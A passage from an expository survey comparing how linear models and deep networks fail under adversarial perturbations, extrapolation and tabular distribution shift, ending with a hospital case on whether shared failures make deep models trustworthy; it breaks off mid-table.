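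Shah and colleagues raise a different objection to comparing networks with linear models. They describe maximum-margin linear classifiers as inherently robust, whereas real networks are brittle, and conclude that linear theory is incomplete.

But even the widest possible margin can be tiny. Tanay and Griffin's model without a penalty was a maximum-margin classifier, but its margin was narrow because it also had to classify the noise images correctly. Shah and colleagues are right about clean data with a wide gap between classes, but the robustness of a maximum-margin classifier depends on the data.

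They attribute the brittleness of networks to reliance on the simplest feature. A network that used all 50 features in their synthetic data could have a margin that grows with the square root of that number, so an adversary would have to change many features to fool it. They searched for a single small change that would fool a trained network on most examples, and 99.6% of that change fell on the simple feature. The harmful change was nearly the same for networks of different designs. A linear model would be brittle in the same direction, but unlike the networks, it couldn't have been much more robust on these data.

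Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network's score can stay constant near each training example and still differ between classes, whereas a linear model's can't, because it changes at the same rate everywhere. Training a network on adversarial examples reduced its error rate on them from 89.4% to 17.9%. For logistic regression, the same training subtracts e times the sum of absolute weights from each example's score for its true class, which pushes the model towards smaller weights. This can remove unnecessary tilt from the decision boundary, but it can't make the score constant near the data. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training also removes tilt from deep networks.

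### Perturbations that carry over to other models

Digits altered to fool a deep network often fool a linear classifier too, which would be unlikely if the two had unrelated weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they gave a linear classifier digits they had altered to fool a deep network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs close to stored patterns, agreed with the deep network on 54.3% of their shared errors and with the linear classifier on 53.6%. The deep network's mistakes were therefore much more like the linear classifier's than the RBF network's, although the linear classifier gave the same answer on only 54.6% of all the digits that fooled the deep network.

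*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) compared more kinds of model on the same digits. Changes designed for logistic regression fooled a linear support vector machine on 91% of digits and a decision tree on 87%. The deep network was the hardest to fool, misclassifying between 0.8% and 38% of the altered digits, depending on which model the changes were designed for. Changes designed for the tree were only about a tenth as large as the rest, so their success rates can't be compared fairly with the others.

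They also trained five copies of each kind of model on separate sets of 10,000 images. Changes designed to make one logistic regression misclassify images worked on the others more than 94% of the time. Between deep networks, the rate was at least 49%. Logistic regressions trained on similar data have similar weights, so it makes sense that they share nearly all their weaknesses. Networks share fewer, even with others of the same kind. These results support the idea that linear models and networks share some errors, but testing a logistic regression wouldn't reveal most of a network's weaknesses.

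On tabular data, the type of model poorly predicts which perturbations will cause errors. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested neural networks, trees and pretrained tabular models on data about loans, phishing websites and intensive care. Each altered record had to remain plausible, so a salary, for example, could not be negative. For the loan data, the table gives the percentage of cases in the class of interest that each model still classified correctly. VIME and STG are neural networks.

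| Changes designed for | VIME | STG | Random forest | XGBoost | TabPFN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No model (original records) | 67.1 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 67.9 | 59.6 |
| VIME | 2.8 | 62.1 | 6.5 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| STG | 56.4 | 52.6 | 55.4 | 58.5 | 52.1 |
| XGBoost | 50.7 | 63.8 | 39.2 | 10.3 | 28.8 |

Changes designed for VIME harmed XGBoost's performance as much as changes designed for XGBoost itself, but they hardly affected STG, another neural network. The pattern also depended on the data, and on the phishing websites, changes designed for VIME only reduced XGBoost's figure from 97.4% to 72.9%. Djilani and colleagues didn't include a linear model, so their results show that the same changes can make both a neural network and a tree model fail, but not how they would affect logistic regression.

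In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained a linear model (logistic regression), a feed-forward network and a transformer on loan applications, and altered only the details that applicants could change themselves. Adversarial training greatly improved robustness to the kind of change used in training and to similar ones. It helped much less against random corruption that sets some values to extremes. Training on a mixture of changes gave the most balanced protection.

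A linear model that is protected against small changes to every feature might not be protected against an extreme value in one feature. Small changes to every feature can move the score in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights, while an extreme value in one feature moves it in proportion to that feature's weight alone. For example, a model with a single weight of 1 is safer against small changes than one with 100 weights of 0.02, since the sums are 1 and 2. But an error of 10 in one feature could move the first model's score by 10 and the second's by only 0.2.

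### What models predict beyond the data

Inputs with small perturbations stay close to the training data. For inputs far from the training data, the prediction depends heavily on the shape of function the model uses.

Suppose a blood value ranged from 0 to 10 in the hospital's past patients, and a new patient has a value of 40. Logistic regression extends the slope it learned. A decision tree groups the patient with every patient above its highest threshold, so its prediction stays the same however far the value rises above that threshold. The predictions of boosted trees and random forests also level off. A kernel machine whose similarity function fades with distance finds no similar past patients, so its score returns to a fixed baseline.

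A ReLU network continues in a straight line, like a linear model, but the slope can differ from one direction to another. Along a ray from the origin, the input is t·u, where u is a direction and t the distance. A network with one hidden layer gives it the score

f(tu) = c + Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, t(wⱼ·u) + bⱼ)

Once t is large enough, each hidden unit is either always on or always off. Units that are off contribute nothing, and each of the others contributes a straight line in t, so the score becomes a straight line too. The same argument works layer by layer in deeper ReLU networks. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analyses this behaviour in trained networks.

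The example can be made concrete with four models that give similar probabilities at the edge of the data:

| Model | Score for blood value x | Probability at 10 | Probability at 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.4x − 2 | 88% | over 99.99% |
| Decision tree | 2 for every x above 8 | 88% | 88% |
| Network that levels off completely | max(0, x − 4) − max(0, x − 8) − 2 | 88% | 88% |
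| Network that almost levels off | max(0, x − 4) − 0.95 max(0, x − 8) − 2 | 89% | 97% |

None of these predictions is always right. If the risk keeps rising, the tree underestimates it for extreme values, and if the risk levels off at 10, logistic regression overestimates it. A network can learn that the risk levels off if it does so within the range of the training data. If the curve bends only after 10, the network has no more information about the bend than logistic regression.

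A blood value far from the training data is easier to handle than the column that marked children in the earlier example, because the blood value, unlike that column, varied in training.

### Why confidence can grow with distance

In logistic regression, moving an input further and further in one direction pushes the predicted probability toward 0% or 100%, because the score keeps growing in size. The only exceptions are directions exactly perpendicular to the weights. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves a similar result for ReLU classifiers. Under a mild condition on the weights, their confidence approaches 100% as the input moves away in almost any direction.

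The last network in the table, for example, has a slope of only 0.05 beyond a blood value of 8, but its score still grows without limit, and the probability reaches 99.9% at a blood value of 100. Only a slope of exactly zero would prevent this, and there is no particular reason for training to produce one.

This confidence is sometimes justified. If the records of ill and healthy patients form two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, a record far out on the ill side is much more likely to come from an ill patient than a healthy one. The model goes wrong when the record belongs to neither group, for example because it describes a different disease. Both logistic regression and an ordinary network classifier have to divide all the probability among the classes they were trained on.

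Goodfellow and colleagues gave digit classifiers 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever a model assigned any digit a probability above 50%.

| Model | Error rate on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifier | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Deep network | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Deep network with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| RBF network | 0% | – |

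The linear classifier and the deep network failed in the same way, but the network failed more often and with more confidence. Part of this difference came from the output layer, since a network with a separate output for each digit can reject them all. The RBF network rejected all the noise because its response weakens as inputs get farther from its stored patterns. It was wrong on 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%. However, RBF units don't generalise well to inputs that differ from the stored patterns.

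### Why some networks drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, describe what looks like the opposite behaviour. As inputs become less like the training data, the predictions of many deep networks drift towards a constant, often close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. If 30% of the hospital's training patients had pneumonia, the network's prediction for a very unfamiliar X-ray would drift towards 30%.

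The two findings involve different kinds of distance from the training data. Hein and colleagues' result concerns inputs that grow ever larger in a fixed direction, but an X-ray in an unfamiliar style can differ greatly from the training images without having larger pixel values.

The last layer shows how each kind can affect the same network. Its score is a·h(x) + b, where h(x) contains the outputs of the hidden units. Suppose b is −0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 30%, and a typical ill patient has a·h(x) = 4:

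| Input | a·h(x) | Probability of pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar X-ray of an ill patient | 4 | 96% |
| Unfamiliar X-ray, hidden units respond a tenth as strongly | 0.4 | 39% |
| Very large input, hidden units respond ten times as strongly | 40 | almost 100% |

Hidden units that have learned to detect certain patterns may respond weakly when those patterns are missing, and the score then falls back towards b. If the input is scaled up, the responses and the confidence both grow.

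Logistic regression can also drift towards a constant prediction. If an image fades towards the training average, its weighted sum shrinks and the constant term mostly determines the prediction. Adding a random unfamiliar pattern has little effect, because in a high-dimensional space such a pattern is almost perpendicular to the weights. So both linear models and neural networks can grow more confident or drift towards a constant.

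Some architectures also limit how much the score can grow. Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, divides each input's hidden values by their standard deviation. If the last layer receives normalised values, its score can't grow without limit, and the straight-line argument no longer applies. Batch normalisation doesn't limit the score, because after training it only multiplies and shifts values by fixed amounts.

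The drift also doesn't always produce low confidence. In the noise experiment, the deep network's false positives were concentrated on certain digits, with 45.3% classified as 5s and none as 8s, yet it was highly confident in them. A hospital that used low confidence to flag unfamiliar X-rays would miss cases like these.

Networks can at least be trained to be less confident on inputs far from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one on random noise until it made no errors on new noise images, without losing accuracy on real digits. A small adversarial change to the noise still caused errors. Logistic regression can't learn to be less confident far from its training data without giving up its predictions for the patients it was trained on, because its slope is the same everywhere.

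## Evidence from medical, financial and other tabular data

On tabular data, linear models are often nearly as accurate as any other method, so a bank or hospital could reasonably use either a regression or a deep network. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that this choice matters less than researchers think. In his view, complex classifiers are only slightly more accurate than simple ones, and changes in the population, wrong labels and other uncertainties easily outweigh that gain. If he is right, the loss of accuracy from a distribution shift should usually be larger than the difference in accuracy between kinds of model.

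### How much a linear model leaves to gain

Hand picked ten datasets at random from a larger collection. For each, he compared the error rate of linear discriminant analysis with the lowest error rate he could find in the literature, and with that of always guessing the most common class. The last column gives the share of the possible improvement over guessing that the linear method achieved. Here are six of the ten:

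| Dataset | Guessing | Linear method | Best method | Share achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% |
| Heart disease | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% |
| Breast cancer | 34.5% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 96% |
| Votes in Congress | 38.6% | 4.6% | 2.7% | 95% |
| Satellite images | 75.8% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 89% |
| Image segmentation | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% |

The lowest share across all ten was 85%. But this measure makes the linear method look better than it is. On image segmentation, the linear method achieved 91% of the possible improvement and still made nearly six times as many errors as the best method. Hand acknowledges this but replies that the difference affects few cases when both error rates are low.

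The linear method was furthest behind on three datasets derived from images, where it trailed by about 7 percentage points. On the three medical datasets, it trailed by 0 to 2.3 points. Even these figures may overstate the gap, because the best of many published results is partly due to luck.

Hand explains the pattern by diminishing returns. Suppose each of d measurements has a correlation of τ with the outcome and a correlation of ρ with every other measurement. Together they explain this share of the variation in the outcome:

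dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

If each measurement has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with every other measurement, one measurement explains 25% of the variance in the outcome, two explain 33%, ten explain 45%, and no number of them can explain more than 50%. Later measurements add little because they mostly repeat information in the earlier ones.

The formula describes adding measurements to a linear model, so it is only an analogy for moving from a linear model to a more complex one. The first reasonable method tried will also produce most of the gains, whichever method it is. When Hand fitted increasingly large neural networks and then increasingly large decision trees to sonar data, the first non-trivial model of each kind brought by far the largest improvement.

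He has a stronger argument for why the exact weights of a linear model often matter little. If the measurements are standardised, any score whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1 has a correlation with the equally weighted score of at least the smallest row average of the measurements' correlation matrix. For ten measurements that all correlate at 0.8 with one another, this lower bound is 0.82. A shift that changes the ideal weights somewhat may therefore do little damage. The argument doesn't cover weights of opposite sign, such as the 20.5 and −19.5 that made one of the earlier models fragile.

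Newer comparisons have mostly left out linear models. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,030 tabular datasets and tested boosted trees, neural networks and TabPFN with their default settings, using TabPFN only on the 1,815 small enough for it. No model family was consistently best. This fits Hand's view that complex methods are hard to rank, but it can't be used to update his table because the study included no linear model and didn't test distribution shift.

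### A bank's customers over five years

Hand expects drift to hurt complex models more than simple ones, because complex models fit fine details of the training population, which are less likely to last than broad patterns. He tested this on customers who took out two-year personal loans from a large UK bank between 1993 and 1997. He trained linear discriminant analysis and a decision tree on every other customer among the first 5,000, then applied both to later customers, up to the 60,000th. He gave more weight to errors on customers who turned out to be bad risks, the rarer class.

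The tree did better at first, but its lead faded from around the 40,000th customer. The bank has to wait two years to find out who repaid, so by the time it knew the outcomes for the first 5,000 customers, it would be considering roughly the 40,000th. It would therefore start using the tree just as the tree's advantage was disappearing.

This is direct evidence for Hand's claim, from a comparison that includes a plain linear model. But it covers only one bank and one tree, and the lead he reports shrinks without reversing. A single tree is usually much less accurate than the boosted trees banks can use now. The argument also depends on the two-year wait. A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient has pneumonia, so it could retrain a complex model before the population changed much.

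Simple patterns don't always last longer, either. In the earlier cold-winter example, the logistic regression missed patients with low temperatures because it had only one weight on temperature, whereas the network had learned that both high and low temperatures are dangerous.

Hand notes that a hospital's patients are never a random sample of all patients, because income, age and local habits affect who seeks treatment. He adds that selection based only on the model's inputs does no harm if those inputs include everything that predicts the illness and the model can represent the true relationship. He doubts that anyone could be confident of both conditions. But a flexible model is more likely to meet the second, so selection does not clearly favor linear models.

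Hand also concludes that simpler models are the better choice when some labels are wrong, because wrong labels make the boundary between classes harder to estimate. That follows if the simple model can represent the boundary. In the earlier examples of label noise, discriminant analysis missed most pneumonia cases and a logistic regression misdiagnosed half of all patients, although neither had memorised anything.

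Correct labels can also become outdated when the definition behind them changes. Banks commonly count a customer as in default after three months of missed payments, but in a different economy they might prefer four. A model fitted very closely to the three-month rule would then have learned details that no longer matter. Hand doesn't claim that the simpler model must perform better in this case, since that depends on how the two definitions differ.

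In a published reply, *Comment*, Friedman (2006) accepted much of this but denied that it implied a lack of important progress. He thought it showed only that the easiest gains come first. In *Rejoinder*, Hand agreed with other commentators that statisticians have good methods for handling drift and selection, but asked how often anyone builds them into a classifier. The dispute is therefore partly about priorities. A bank that tracks drift and updates its model may keep an advantage that a bank with a fixed model would lose.

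### Fifteen tables with a built-in shift

Tabular models long lacked a standard test under distribution shift. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in which the training and test data come from different real populations. For example, a model might learn from some regions of the United States and then predict who votes in another. They compared 19 methods, including boosted trees, a simple network, five networks designed for tables and many methods meant to improve robustness, but they did not include plain logistic regression.

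Gardner and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on each task with the better of two tuned boosted-tree programs. The loss ranged from 1.25 points, for predicting income in another region, to 34.49 points, for predicting whether pupils at other schools would answer a question correctly. The median was 5.1 points. The researchers chose only tasks on which tuned models lost accuracy, so these figures don't show how often a shift reduces accuracy.

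No method consistently beat the boosted trees. The methods designed for robustness tended to narrow the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy by lowering in-distribution accuracy, which does not help a hospital reduce wrong diagnoses after a distribution shift.

The loss was larger on tasks where the proportion of positive cases changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. A model can lose accuracy in this way without getting any worse at recognising either class. Suppose a model detects 60% of patients with pneumonia and correctly clears 95% of those without it:

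| Share of patients with pneumonia | Ill patients detected | Healthy patients cleared | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 60% | 95% | 91.5% |
| 40% | 60% | 95% | 81.0% |

Accuracy falls by 10.5 points because the model does worse on ill patients, who have become more common. A logistic regression and a deep network with the same detection rates would lose the same amount. Both could recover some of it by lowering the threshold for a diagnosis.

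Gardner and colleagues report a linear trend across tasks and models, like the one found for images. ID accuracy and the change in the proportion of positive cases together accounted for about 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. That figure is less informative than it sounds because the analysis pools 15 tasks of very different difficulty. If all models score about 90% before the shift and 85% after it on one task, and about 70% and then 65% on another, the pooled results will fit a line closely. This can happen even if, within each task, models with higher ID accuracy have no higher OOD accuracy.

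In *Empirical Evaluation Of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine pretrained models on three of the same tasks: repayment of home-equity loans, high lead levels in children's blood, and voting. They tested no linear or tree-based models. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, and it doesn't change just because positive cases become more or less common.

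AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under the shifts. On the loan data, the nine pretrained models had AUCs from 0.70 to 0.74 before the shift, a spread about as large as a typical drop.

The size of the performance drop on the loan data also depends heavily on the measure. The boosted trees in TableShift lost 22.6 points of accuracy, whereas the pretrained models lost at most 0.06 in AUC. The two figures come from different models, but together they suggest that most of the lost accuracy comes from the change in how many customers repay, and that the models still rank customers almost as well as before.

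There are several reasons to be cautious about this study. The ID test set for loans has only 278 customers, so an AUC of about 0.72 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, which is as large as many of the losses. The paper is also inconsistent about which shift did the most harm. In most places it names the lead data, but in one it names a change in the frequency of labels. Finally, its comparison of pretraining data counts TabPFN among the models pretrained on real tables, although TabPFN's developers pretrained the original model and version 2 on synthetic ones.

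A very complex model isn't necessarily fragile. Zhang and colleagues found that TabPFN, used without any adjustment, sometimes predicted better under covariate shift than a recent statistical method designed for that problem.

### Another state, or a neglected group

In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) provide the best test, apart from Hand's own, of whether a shift removes a complex model's lead. They predicted people's income category from survey data for Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan, using models trained either in the same state or in one of the other two. Each state was the test state once in both cases, so the averages are comparable. The main results include no linear model.

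| Model | Trained in the same state | Trained in another state | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple neural network | 77.90% | 77.17% | 0.73 |
| XGBoost | 79.13% | 78.15% | 0.98 |
| TabPFN | 79.64% | 78.15% | 1.49 |
| TabFM, another pretrained model | 79.63% | 78.32% | 1.31 |

The most accurate models lost the most from the shift, as Hand would expect. TabPFN's half-point lead over XGBoost disappeared, and its lead over the simple network shrank from 1.7 points to 1.0. But the original 1.7-point gap was larger than any model's loss from the shift, so for a mild shift like this one, the choice of model matters about as much as the shift does.

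The balance is very different when the test concerns a neglected group. On five other datasets, Kim and colleagues paired a yes-or-no attribute with the label to form four groups, such as married people with high incomes. They then calculated each model's average accuracy over the groups and its accuracy on the worst one:

| Model | Average over groups | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple neural network | 72.1% | 44.7% |
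| XGBoost | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| CatBoost, another boosted-tree program | 72.8% | 46.0% |
| TabPFN | 73.8% | 47.9% |
| TabPFN adapted to protect the worst group | 79.3% | 72.6% |

The first four models differ by about 3 points on the worst group, and each does about 26 points worse on that group than on average.

A simple bound shows why this matters when the mix of patients changes. For any fixed model, linear or deep, the average error can change by at most

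(change in the groups' shares) × (highest group error − lowest group error)

where the change in shares is half the sum of the absolute changes. Suppose a hospital's model is wrong for 5% of a large group and 35% of a small one. If the small group grows from 10% to 30% of patients, overall error rises by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points, from 8% to 14%. Switching to a model with 3 points less error on the small group would bring the 14% down to only 13.1%.

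TabPFN is weak on small groups because its predictions for them draw heavily on records from other groups. The version that Kim and colleagues used predicts by a weighted vote of the labelled records, giving more weight, called attention, to those that seem more relevant. In a simulation where two groups each made up 45% of the training data and two others each made up 5%, a typical member of a large group received 97% of its votes from its own group, while a typical member of a small group received only 23%.

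Kim and colleagues repaired much of this by retraining only the 8,320 numbers that adjust the weights, about 0.016% of the model. They clustered the training records within each class and trained the model to reduce its loss on the cluster where it performed worst. Retraining the whole model to reduce average loss left worst-group accuracy at 48.0%, while retraining it to reduce worst-cluster loss raised accuracy to 69.0%. The objective made far more difference than the type of model or which parameters were retrained.

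Part of the improvement may come from the new objective giving the less common label more weight, much as a lower threshold would. The label helps define the groups, so a model that rarely predicts the less common label will do badly on two of them. Logistic regression could fail in the same way, and the same objective or a lower threshold might reduce the failure in both kinds of model. Testing this would require training logistic regression with both objectives on the same five datasets.

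### Missing regions of a table

The kind of model mattered much more when Dimitriadis and colleagues removed whole regions from the training data. They compared LightGBM with an additive model, which sums a smooth curve for each feature and a smooth surface for each pair of features. The additive model is more flexible than a plain linear model, which they didn't test.

The researchers split 40 datasets by using an evolutionary algorithm to search each one for a connected region that was especially hard to predict from the records outside it. They then dropped the datasets on which neither model had predicted well before the split, and those on which both failed or both did very well after it. This left 22 datasets for the comparison.

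R² here is the share of variation in the outcome that a model predicts, and it is negative when the model does worse than guessing the average. It fell by an average of 0.30 for the additive model and 0.55 for LightGBM. The p-value for the difference was 0.006 with a bootstrap test and 0.023 with a t-test.

Two datasets, on laptop prices and treasury rates, account for over 60% of the average difference. The median losses were closer, at 0.23 and 0.37. The additive model still lost less on 18 of the 22 datasets, and a sign test, which ignores the size of each difference, gives a p-value of 0.004. So the advantage doesn't depend on those two datasets, although its average size does.

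Additive structure can help because it lets a model combine effects learned separately. Suppose the hospital has treated many old patients with normal oxygen levels and many young ones with low levels, but hardly any old patients with low levels. An additive model can estimate the effect of age from the first group and the effect of low oxygen from the second, then add them. A boosted-tree model often gives old patients with low levels much the same prediction as the most similar patients in its training data.

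This works only if the effects add up. On one of the 22 datasets, the additive model's R² fell by 0.87 and LightGBM's by 0.20. The search may also have favoured the additive model. For 28 of the original 40 datasets, it looked for regions where a nearest-neighbour method failed, and trees also depend heavily on nearby examples.

In this test, the difference between the two models was nearly as large as the better one's loss under the shift. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a shift makes the choice of model unimportant, but it does support Hand's preference for simple structure. Logistic regression also has an additive score, but if its straight lines fit the data poorly, it may be inaccurate even before the shift.

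### Faulty sensors

Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, studied models that use readings from other sensors to estimate something hard to measure, such as the charge left in a battery. They used nine datasets and corrupted one sensor at a time in ten ways, including constant offsets, slow drifts, random noise and readings stuck at one value. They compared two boosted-tree programs with four neural networks, but again included no linear model.

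The faults raised average error to 1.28 times its clean-data level for XGBoost, 1.39 times for CatBoost, and between 1.40 and 2.11 times for the networks. The least affected network had nearly the same relative increase as CatBoost, and the networks differed much more from one another than that network did from either tree model.

These ratios can't show which model to use, because the models had different errors on clean data. Here are the results for XGBoost and ModernTCN, the network with the highest ratio, on two of the tasks. Each clean error is the error under faults divided by the published ratio.

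| Task | Model | Error on clean data | Average error with a faulty sensor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart rate | XGBoost | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| Heart rate | ModernTCN | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Tyre temperature | XGBoost | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Tyre temperature | ModernTCN | 2.4 | 11.4 |

On heart rate, the network's error more than doubled but was still less than half that of XGBoost. On tyre temperature, the network was better with clean data and much worse with a faulty sensor. A company that compared only the errors on clean data would choose the network for both tasks, which would be the wrong choice for tyre temperature if a sensor failed.

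The trees probably do well with faulty sensors because their predictions level off at extreme readings. A linear model's predictions don't, so a fault in a sensor with a large weight could cause large errors. The trees' results therefore don't show that simple models in general tolerate faulty sensors.

Training can also close the gap. Adversarial training reduced the ratio for one transformer from 1.72 to 1.25, slightly below XGBoost's, but made it somewhat less accurate on clean data. The researchers trained another version of the transformer with whole sensors randomly switched off. Its error rose by only 3% when they replaced the faulty readings with the training average, which assumes that someone had detected the fault. Detecting broken sensors may therefore help more than switching to a different kind of model.

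### Shifts between groups of patients

Seven of the TableShift tasks concern health. The table gives the accuracy that a tuned boosted-tree model lost on each:

| Prediction | What differed between training and test patients | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | type of insurance | 6.3 |
| Sepsis within six hours | length of stay | 6.1 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients within 30 days | source of admission | 5.9 |
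| High blood lead in children | poverty level | 5.1 |
| Diabetes | race | 4.5 |
| High blood pressure | body-mass index | 4.4 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | type of insurance | 3.4 |

On Hand's three medical datasets, a linear method was 0 to 2.3 points behind the best published result, a smaller gap than any loss in this table. The comparison is rough, because the datasets differ and Gardner and colleagues deliberately looked for tasks with a loss. Still, it suggests that for this kind of shift, a hospital has more to gain from testing its model on the new patients than from replacing a well-tuned regression with something more complex.

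These figures don't show whether a regression would also have lost 5 points, or more or fewer. If a loss comes mainly from a change in how common the illness is, a regression should lose a similar amount. If the new patients have combinations of features that were rare in the training data, the two kinds of model could differ as much as LightGBM and the additive model did.

The seven tasks also compare groups of patients, not years or hospitals, and accuracy does not measure whether predicted risks are right. If an illness becomes rarer or its treatment improves, a model can still rank patients correctly even though only 10% of those it gives a 20% risk fall ill. A doctor who treats everyone above 20% would then treat many people unnecessarily. To compare the predicted risks of the two kinds of model, a hospital could fit a logistic regression and a neural network to the same early records,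 leave both unchanged, and check each year how many patients in each band of predicted risk fell ill.

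## What shared failures would say about trusting deep models

Suppose the hospital has used its logistic regression for ten years and wants to replace it with a neural network. When a doctor objects, a colleague offers a reassuring argument:

1. We understand how linear models fail.
2. Deep networks fail in the same ways.
3. So the tests and safeguards that made us trust the regression will work for the network.

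The conclusion that neural networks fail in the same ways as linear models could mean that theory about linear models helps predict how networks fail, that checks designed for linear models also work on networks, or that a network is no riskier than the regression it replaces. Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before, and it is easy to prove only the first and then act as if the third were true.

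The argument also has a gap, because networks could have every failure that linear models have and still have others. Someone who has worked only with linear models won't know to check for those.

### What linear theory predicts

The weakest claim has good support. Theory about linear models correctly predicted which failures pretraining would repair in networks. It also correctly predicted that duplicating some training examples would make networks rely more on a spurious feature, and it led to a change in the loss that stopped a network from memorising wrong labels. But the second premise is only partly true, because blurring images made interpolating linear models more accurate and ResNets less accurate, and feature contamination doesn't occur in linear networks.

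*On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model* suggests a reason for the successes. Many changes to a network's weights may affect only a small group of similar examples, and the right answer may vary almost linearly within each group. If so, learning each group would resemble a small linear regression, and a collection of different regressions would describe the network better than a single one.

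The author hasn't tested this and isn't sure it is right. If it is, the hospital's network might behave like one regression for elderly patients and another for young adults, so good behaviour in one group would be weak evidence of good behaviour in the other.

### A rule that several models learned

Understanding a type of failure in theory doesn't mean anyone will notice it in a particular model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

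Another model consisted of rules that people could read, and one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would deny these patients the treatment that had protected them.

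Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 20% die if they don't, and the hospital admits everyone with a predicted risk above 8%. If the patients with asthma in the training data all got intensive care, a model that has learned the data perfectly gives such patients a risk of 5%. The hospital then sends them home, and 15 more die out of every 100. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the patients with asthma in the test data also got intensive care. Predicting a low risk for them would even improve the model's score.

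Whether the rule is a mistake depends on how the model is used. In the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says a model with this rule is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

The project's logistic regression had also learned the rule, and the researchers could correct it by changing the weight on asthma from negative to zero or positive. Nobody showed that the neural networks had learned it. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks "certainly" had, but Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, says only "probably". The inference is reasonable because the pattern was real, so any model that fitted the data well would tend to use it, which would make the failure structural.

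The researchers still rejected the networks and chose logistic regression. They knew several ways to remove the asthma rule from a network, such as retraining it without that feature, but they were more worried about similar rules they hadn't noticed. For example, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

Testing is a poor way to find rules that affect small groups. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 patients in a trial are pregnant, and the network makes no dangerous errors on them. The true rate of dangerous errors for pregnant patients could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A doctor using a regression can look at the weight on pregnancy before the trial starts.

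So even if both models had the same failure, people could see it only in the regression. The regression was safer to use because the researchers could inspect and edit it, and a network doesn't become easier to inspect or edit by failing in the same way.

### What people miss in readable models

People can also overlook a bad rule in a model they can read. Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the same project. It learned the asthma rule again, and it also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Researchers on the original project hadn't recognised these two patterns, although some of their models were readable.

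Individual weights can also mislead. One of the earlier linear models used readings from two devices that measure lack of oxygen, with weights of 20.5 and −19.5. A doctor who looked only at the second weight would conclude that lack of oxygen protects patients. The weights make sense only together, and a table with 50 correlated columns could contain many such combinations.

Too much detail can distract people from a model's mistakes. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a total of 3,800 people without special training estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some also saw the model's weights. People who saw the weights of a two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict.

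But the model greatly overestimated the prices of apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and people who saw the weights were less likely to correct this. The difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that these apartments were unusual. In another experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than people who saw them in the earlier experiments.

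These participants judged individual predictions, whereas the pneumonia researchers reviewed a whole model. The two results are compatible if readable weights help experts find bad rules before a model goes into use but don't help a busy user spot a bad prediction. A hospital could therefore have specialists review the weights and ask doctors to write down their own estimate before seeing the model's.

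### Which checks carry over

Checks that need only a model's predictions or the ability to retrain it generally work for both linear models and neural networks. Other checks depend on the simple form of linear regression.

| Check | Logistic regression | Deep network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test on patients from another hospital | works | works |
| Compare predicted risks with outcomes every year | works | works |
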